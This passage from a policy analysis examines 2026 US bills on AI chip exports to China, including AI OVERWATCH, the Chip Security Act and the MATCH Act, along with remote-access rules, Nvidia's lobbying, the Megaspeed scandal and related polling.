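| Notice before licensing other chips | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
| Resolution to block a licence | Yes, with priority for votes | No procedure alongside the notice | Yes, without priority for votes | Congress could block a licence within 30 days |

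Mast borrowed the review from the law on arms sales, which has worked this way since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales in that time, none of which stopped a sale. Congress has had more influence through an informal practice in which the State Department consults the committees first and generally waits if a senior member objects. AI OVERWATCH has no equivalent practice, and an administration that dislikes the bill has little reason to create one. The administration overrode such an objection in February 2025 to sell $8 billion of arms to Israel. The review would therefore probably do more to publicise chip licences than to stop them.

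A ban is firmer than review because Congress does not have to act again. Khawam still sees a strong case for reviewing sales of the most powerful chips instead, since a ban can long outlast the reasons for it. An 18-month limit answers much of that objection. Khawam gives less weight to the objection that the bill intrudes on the president's control of foreign affairs. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and in the defence bill for fiscal 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department's arms controls.

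The introduced bills would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration submitted its strategy. That would have undone the H200 approvals described earlier. In its July summary of the Senate defence-bill version, the Office of Senator Jim Banks lists neither step. The certifications in that summary are also closer to the H200 rule. They cover American supply, foundry capacity, existing limits on buyers and uses, and unauthorised remote access, but not the balance of computing power between the two countries.

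### Tracking chips after export

Even a complete ban on sales would not stop smugglers from buying chips in a third country. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. According to Faisal, Cotton's Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

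A location check could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is now in Shenzhen, while an inventory check could show that 200 chips are missing from a warehouse but not where they went. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The bill would make this kind of policy a legal duty for all sellers.

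Tracking would mostly reveal smuggling after it had happened. Once a chip is in China, American officials can punish the seller or refuse the next order, but they cannot easily get the chip back. Tracking also would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips from a lawful owner, because the chips would be where they are allowed to be.

The technology industry opposes the bill and also opposes AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act. One commercial worry is that tracking could deter buyers. Chinese authorities cited security when they told companies not to buy the H20, and they would have a stronger reason to reject a chip that reports its location to an American company. Buyers in friendly countries might also object.

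### Renting chips abroad

S. 4456 has the same gap as GAIN on remote access, so a Malaysian company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to Chinese customers without needing a licence under the bill. It also keeps GAIN's looser licensing for trusted American companies that build data centres abroad, though Mast's June version would make those companies check who their customers are.

The Remote Access Security Act, a separate House bill, addresses a gap in the Export Control Reform Act, which is built around the movement of goods and technology. The bill would let the Commerce Department also control the use of restricted chips over a network, but would not require it to do so. The negotiators' version of AI OVERWATCH goes further by directly targeting Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by McCormick.

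BIS acted before Congress did, issuing an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect before the agency has settled the last details. The rule, released on 16 November 2026 and in effect from 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang.

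The rule and the proposed legislation aim at the same customers, but BIS could withdraw the rule as easily as it issued it. The rule also depends on what counts as "significant". A Chinese company could rent small amounts from many providers, or through a company that hides its ownership. Splitting up the work this way would be awkward for training a large model, which needs many chips working closely together, but much easier for inference, because different data centres can serve different users.

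Data-centre owners in South-East Asia would bear much of the cost, since they would have to investigate their customers and turn some away. Some might buy Chinese chips for their Chinese tenants, if Huawei had any to spare.

### Chipmaking machines

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers chipmaking machines, because the other bills would matter much less if China could make enough good chips itself. The most important machines come from ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron of Japan is another large supplier. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American export controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

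The bill also covers servicing, meaning repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories. Restricting servicing could have an effect sooner than banning new machines, because complex equipment needs regular maintenance. An earlier version prohibited servicing outright. During negotiations over the defence bill, lawmakers replaced that ban with a requirement that ASML and others get permission from the US executive branch to service restricted machines.

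Chinese factories would keep their existing machines and any spare parts they have stored, and their own engineers could still make some repairs. The bill would not restrict imported chips. Its effect would build over years, as China found it harder to expand production.

The loudest critics of the MATCH Act are Dutch. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and the company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. In November the Dutch government rejected the bill, citing sovereignty as well as the economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The sovereignty complaint is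 serious, because Washington would be deciding what a Dutch company may sell from the Netherlands. But American controls achieve little if Chinese factories can buy the same kind of machine from an ally.

### The effect of denying chips

All these bills are based on the assumption that China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied. The best numerical support is Khawam's estimate that China could buy up to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the H200 rule's cap, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies Chinese production of around 450,000, so a full year's purchases at the cap would triple the new supply to about 1.35 million. Khawam judges that the imported chips alone would be enough to train models as good as the American frontier systems of early 2026.

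However, the figure is an upper limit. BIS had approved almost that many by May 2026, but few had arrived by July. The calculation also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Counting those would increase the starting supply, so H200 sales would add proportionally less to it.

There is other evidence that China is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This does not measure the gap between the two countries, since China may spread its chips more widely. But Epoch AI says China has abundant energy, and attributes the difference between the sites to Huawei making far fewer chips than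 Nvidia and its best chips being less energy-efficient.

Chinese developers describe the same shortage. At a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the lack of computing power. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas Nvidia chips. Companies that want more chips have a reason to say such things, but the Moonshot report suggests that remote access matters a great deal to them.

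Supporters of sales argue that strict controls help Huawei. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that they had let Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon take market share while American companies lost revenue. In this view, a ban gives Huawei customers who have nowhere else to go, and their money and technical feedback help it improve. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, the United States keeps the revenue and the ability to cut them off later. Threatening to do so would have little effect if China had already learned to do without American chips.

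Chinese companies are learning to run their models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Handling this traffic is inference, which Chinese chips can take over more easily than training a leading model. Still, using Huawei chips for inference frees Nvidia chips for other work.

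It is less clear that more American sales would have prevented this. Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 after Trump allowed it, and told them to pause their orders when he allowed the H200. It later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring companies to also buy Chinese chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". A government with that aim will let in enough American chips to help its developers while keeping enough domestic demand for Huawei, so Beijing can limit how much dependence Sacks's policy creates.

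Beijing's reluctance also weakens the case for a ban, because a ban would achieve little if China meant to refuse the chips anyway. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in its third quarter partly support his view, since companies bought chips when both governments allowed it.

There is good evidence that denying China chips limits its computing power for the next few years, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes Huawei stronger afterwards. S. 4456 would order the administration to study the second question, in a strategy that must determine whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it had access to American chips.

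### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

By 4 December 2026, negotiators appeared to have agreed to include AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. Scott's support is public, but the agreement among House and Senate leaders is so far known only from reports. Faisal describes it as already made, while Political Wire, quoting Politico, more cautiously mentions measures that "committee lawmakers want included".

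The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills, and the full House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. The Senate's defence bill, which carried the three bills in its manager's amendment, was stalled because Democrats had voted on 14 July against opening debate, over the Iran war and the cost of the package. In late August, conservative groups were still asking House leaders to accept the chip measures, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

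According to press reports, the main terms are an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales, the 30-day review, the remote access language, the tracking requirement and the softer rule on servicing. Congress had not released the text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Details such as how Congress would block a licence could still change. Both chambers must then pass the bill and Trump must sign it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calls the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

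## Lobbying for and against the bills

In late 2025 Nvidia and the White House both opposed the GAIN AI Act, so it is hard to separate the company's influence from the administration's. Only the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the measure, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

### How GAIN fell out of the defence bill

Before the Senate vote, Nvidia publicly attacked the measure as the work of "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and portrayed it as left-wing paranoia. Some supporters came from AI safety groups, but others were Republicans worried about China, including Banks, who wrote the measure. The attack shocked these Republicans, and the Senate passed the measure anyway.

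Nvidia found more support in the administration. Sacks led an effort to drop the bill, and the White House Office of Legislative Affairs joined him before Thanksgiving. Officials called members of Congress, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose it, according to Axios, which cited four sources. By then, Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none".

In Washington on 3 December, Huang discussed export controls with Trump, met privately with Republicans from the Senate Banking Committee, and spoke to reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office. He said he supported export controls and wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). But he also argued that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. He said Chinese customers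 would not accept degraded chips, so American companies should offer them the most competitive chips they could.

Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the meeting a healthy discussion. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped it because he didn't consider Huang an objective source. "He's got more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost," he told reporters. Warren, whose party did not take part in the meeting, accused Huang of lobbying Republicans in secret and asked for public testimony.

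Huang's wish for Americans to have chips "first" is close to the principle behind GAIN. But Nvidia objected to making it a legal condition of sales to China, because it considered the requirement unnecessary and harmful to competition.

That week, negotiators left GAIN out of the defence bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, described the omission as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Huang's visit probably had little effect on the outcome, since GAIN already had little chance of passing before he arrived. The visit may have mattered more for Trump's decision days later to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

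### Chip sellers and chip buyers

The technology industry was split over GAIN. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* listed Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents and Microsoft as a supporter. Nvidia had the most to lose, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reported that it had missed an estimated $50 billion in sales because of export controls on China. The association represents other companies that want access to Chinese customers. AMD sells AI chips to China under the same licensing system as Nvidia, and in 2026 the two companies lobbied together against the new bills.

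GAIN would have given Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, priority over Chinese cloud companies for scarce chips. Its exemption for trusted American companies would also have made it easier for them to equip data centres abroad.

The sponsors added the exemption only after the Senate vote, and Axios reported that Amazon and Microsoft liked the changes, so the exemption may have helped to win or keep their support. Amazon's position is less certain than Microsoft's because TTNews counted both companies as supporters, while Nextgov/FCW mentioned only Microsoft.

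Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also favours strict controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for them in public. The company needs large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers that could train better models if they had more American chips. Keeping chips from China therefore helps Anthropic commercially, whether or not its security argument is right.

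### Lobbying money and the White House

Nvidia, the main opponent of the GAIN AI Act, increased its spending on federal lobbying from $640,000 in 2024 to about $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The bill's two best-known corporate supporters, Microsoft and Amazon, spent $9.36 million and $17.89 million in 2025. Together they spent more than five times as much as Nvidia but did not get the bill passed.

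Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which cited CNBC. Nvidia had spent $1.29 million in the first quarter, and its spending stayed near the 2025 rate while the new chip bills moved through Congress.

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. In its first-quarter filing, Nvidia (2026) reported lobbying on trade, energy, labour, computing and defence. Under trade it named the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It did not say how much of its spending went to those bills, or whether it supported or opposed them. Its lobbyists had contacted both chambers, the Commerce and Treasury departments and several White House offices, including the National Security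 Council. One of the five lobbyists listed under trade had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, Mast's predecessor as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Huang is not listed as a lobbyist, but his access to Trump probably helped Nvidia more than anything its registered lobbyists did.

Anthropic's total is also hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, defence procurement and health care, among other subjects. In June, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Some of its lobbying on "export controls" may therefore have concerned its own models rather than Nvidia's chips.

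White House opposition explains the removal of GAIN better than lobbying spending does. The Senate had passed the measure despite Nvidia's campaign, and its prospects collapsed once the administration worked against it in the House. GAIN could have survived being left out of the House defence bill. The FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese technology, was also only in the Senate's version, and one of Nextgov/FCW's sources was confident that it would survive. The comparison is imperfect, because the FIGHT China Act did not threaten Nvidia's sales in the same way.

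But Nvidia may have helped to create that opposition. Axios reported that Huang had convinced key officials that it was good for an American company to serve the Chinese market. However, his request that Trump raise chip sales with Xi caused infighting in the administration, and officials blocked it. Sacks also had his own reasons for favouring exports and might well have opposed the bill without Nvidia's influence. Nvidia probably could not have removed the bill without the White House's support.

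### Efforts to weaken AI OVERWATCH

Huang opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, saying that Commerce controlled exports "for good reason" and that one enforcer in government was enough. On 15 January, the day after Trump formally approved H200 sales, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X.

Reports that someone paid right-wing pundits to post against the bill began with Johnston's (2026) article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* in the newsletter Model Republic. He found the same phrases in many of the posts, including "Democrats and their Deep State partners" in two of them. Two posts also spelled "AI" with a lower-case L instead of a capital I, a mistake people rarely make unless they are copying text. Several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays influencers to post.

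Johnston had good evidence that some of the posts shared a source, but no evidence that anyone had paid for them. He acknowledged that talking points might have circulated among political allies. Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered his request for comment. The Daily Caller News Foundation, which repeated his findings, also noted that there was no direct evidence of payment.

A month later, Johnston wrote in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that the evidence had pointed to a paid operation, probably run by Influenceable. That was firmer than his original conclusion. He had since found a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centres, which makes an organised operation more plausible but does not identify a client. Nvidia's obvious motive for opposing AI OVERWATCH is not evidence that it paid anyone.

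Some of the posts were wrong. One claimed that a long list of Democrats had sponsored the bill, when all its sponsors at the time were Republicans. Sacks replied "Correct" to another misleading post. The posts had little visible effect on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill overwhelmingly less than a week after they began.

Nvidia and AMD then turned to the administration, as opponents of GAIN had done. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a Politico report of 29 September that both companies had stepped up their lobbying of the White House and senior Commerce officials. The companies wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including AI OVERWATCH and changes to the Chip Security Act. Huang was expected at the White House on the day of the report for a meeting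 on AI with Trump and Johnson.

Like Sacks, the companies argued that strict controls would help Chinese chipmakers. Mills cited a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about half. The forecast supports the companies' warning about Huawei, but it is weaker evidence that the new bills would cause this shift, because it covers a year in which Washington was licensing H200 sales and Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

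### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The Megaspeed scandal broke in November, while Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. Lawmakers wanted to know whether the company had sent Nvidia chips to China or had only rented Chinese customers remote access to them, and what Nvidia had known.

Stanciuc's *‘We want to know why’* (2026) reported on 18 November that Huang and Lutnick had agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee. Huang first answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026). That session, on 1 December, lasted more than 11 hours. The public Senate hearing followed on 3 December, exactly a year after the private meeting that Warren had criticised.

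Huang acknowledged smuggling but said it happened further down the supply chain, after computer makers had bought the chips and built them into systems (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that knowing the end users was a "real problem" because they were not his customers. He also doubted that every customer or country would accept Nvidia's tracking software. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can cite both answers, since a legal requirement would not depend on customers' voluntary cooperation.

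In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China, but acknowledged that recent reports had raised more questions. These denials concern what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert them. Huang promised to keep investigating and described new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

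CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, who is accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. According to the report, he denied having had any indication of such ties.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." His answer makes the department's assurance less convincing, although investigators could have examined the matter without interviewing him.

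Huang conceded little on policy. He told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. She called this "totally unacceptable". His position is compatible with his comments to reporters a year earlier about degraded chips, because the H200 is an older product that Nvidia can sell to China without reducing its performance. His position would also allow a ban on Blackwell, though he did not endorse one in his written statement.

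Scott opened the hearing by saying that the door to China "must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). His support for the chip measures became public the same day. Ricketts, the sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, told Huang that he did not believe a word Huang said and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

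The bills already had strong support before the scandal. House Foreign Affairs had approved AI OVERWATCH in January, and by July the Senate's defence bill included it. But the scandal probably made it harder for Scott to hold the bills back, or for the White House to intervene on Nvidia's behalf again. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. But after the hearing, a White House spokesman said that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". That position would make it awkward for the administration to lobby against a ban on Blackwell sales.

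### Public opinion

In an Economist/YouGov poll of 27 to 30 November, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's part in Huang's return and 19 percent approved, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). These responses reflect views of Trump and Huang more than views of export policy. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the midterm elections, found broader concern about China, with seven in ten Americans considering it important for the US military to defend Taiwan against Chinese aggression.

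The best evidence on the bills themselves is an online survey of 1,023 likely voters conducted on 18 June by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation (AIPI, 2026). It reported majority support for the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. The MATCH Act had 63 percent in favour and 14 percent against, with support highest among Republicans, at 77 percent.

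The wording of AIPI's questions probably increased support for restrictions. AIPI told respondents that the MATCH Act would make companies in allied countries follow "the same rules that U.S. companies adopted", which sounds fair and leaves out the allies' objections. In another question, 64 percent preferred to restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, while 25 percent preferred to maximise exports. The first option assumes that security requires the restriction. Nvidia and its critics disagree about that, so a voter could choose the option and still support H200 sales.
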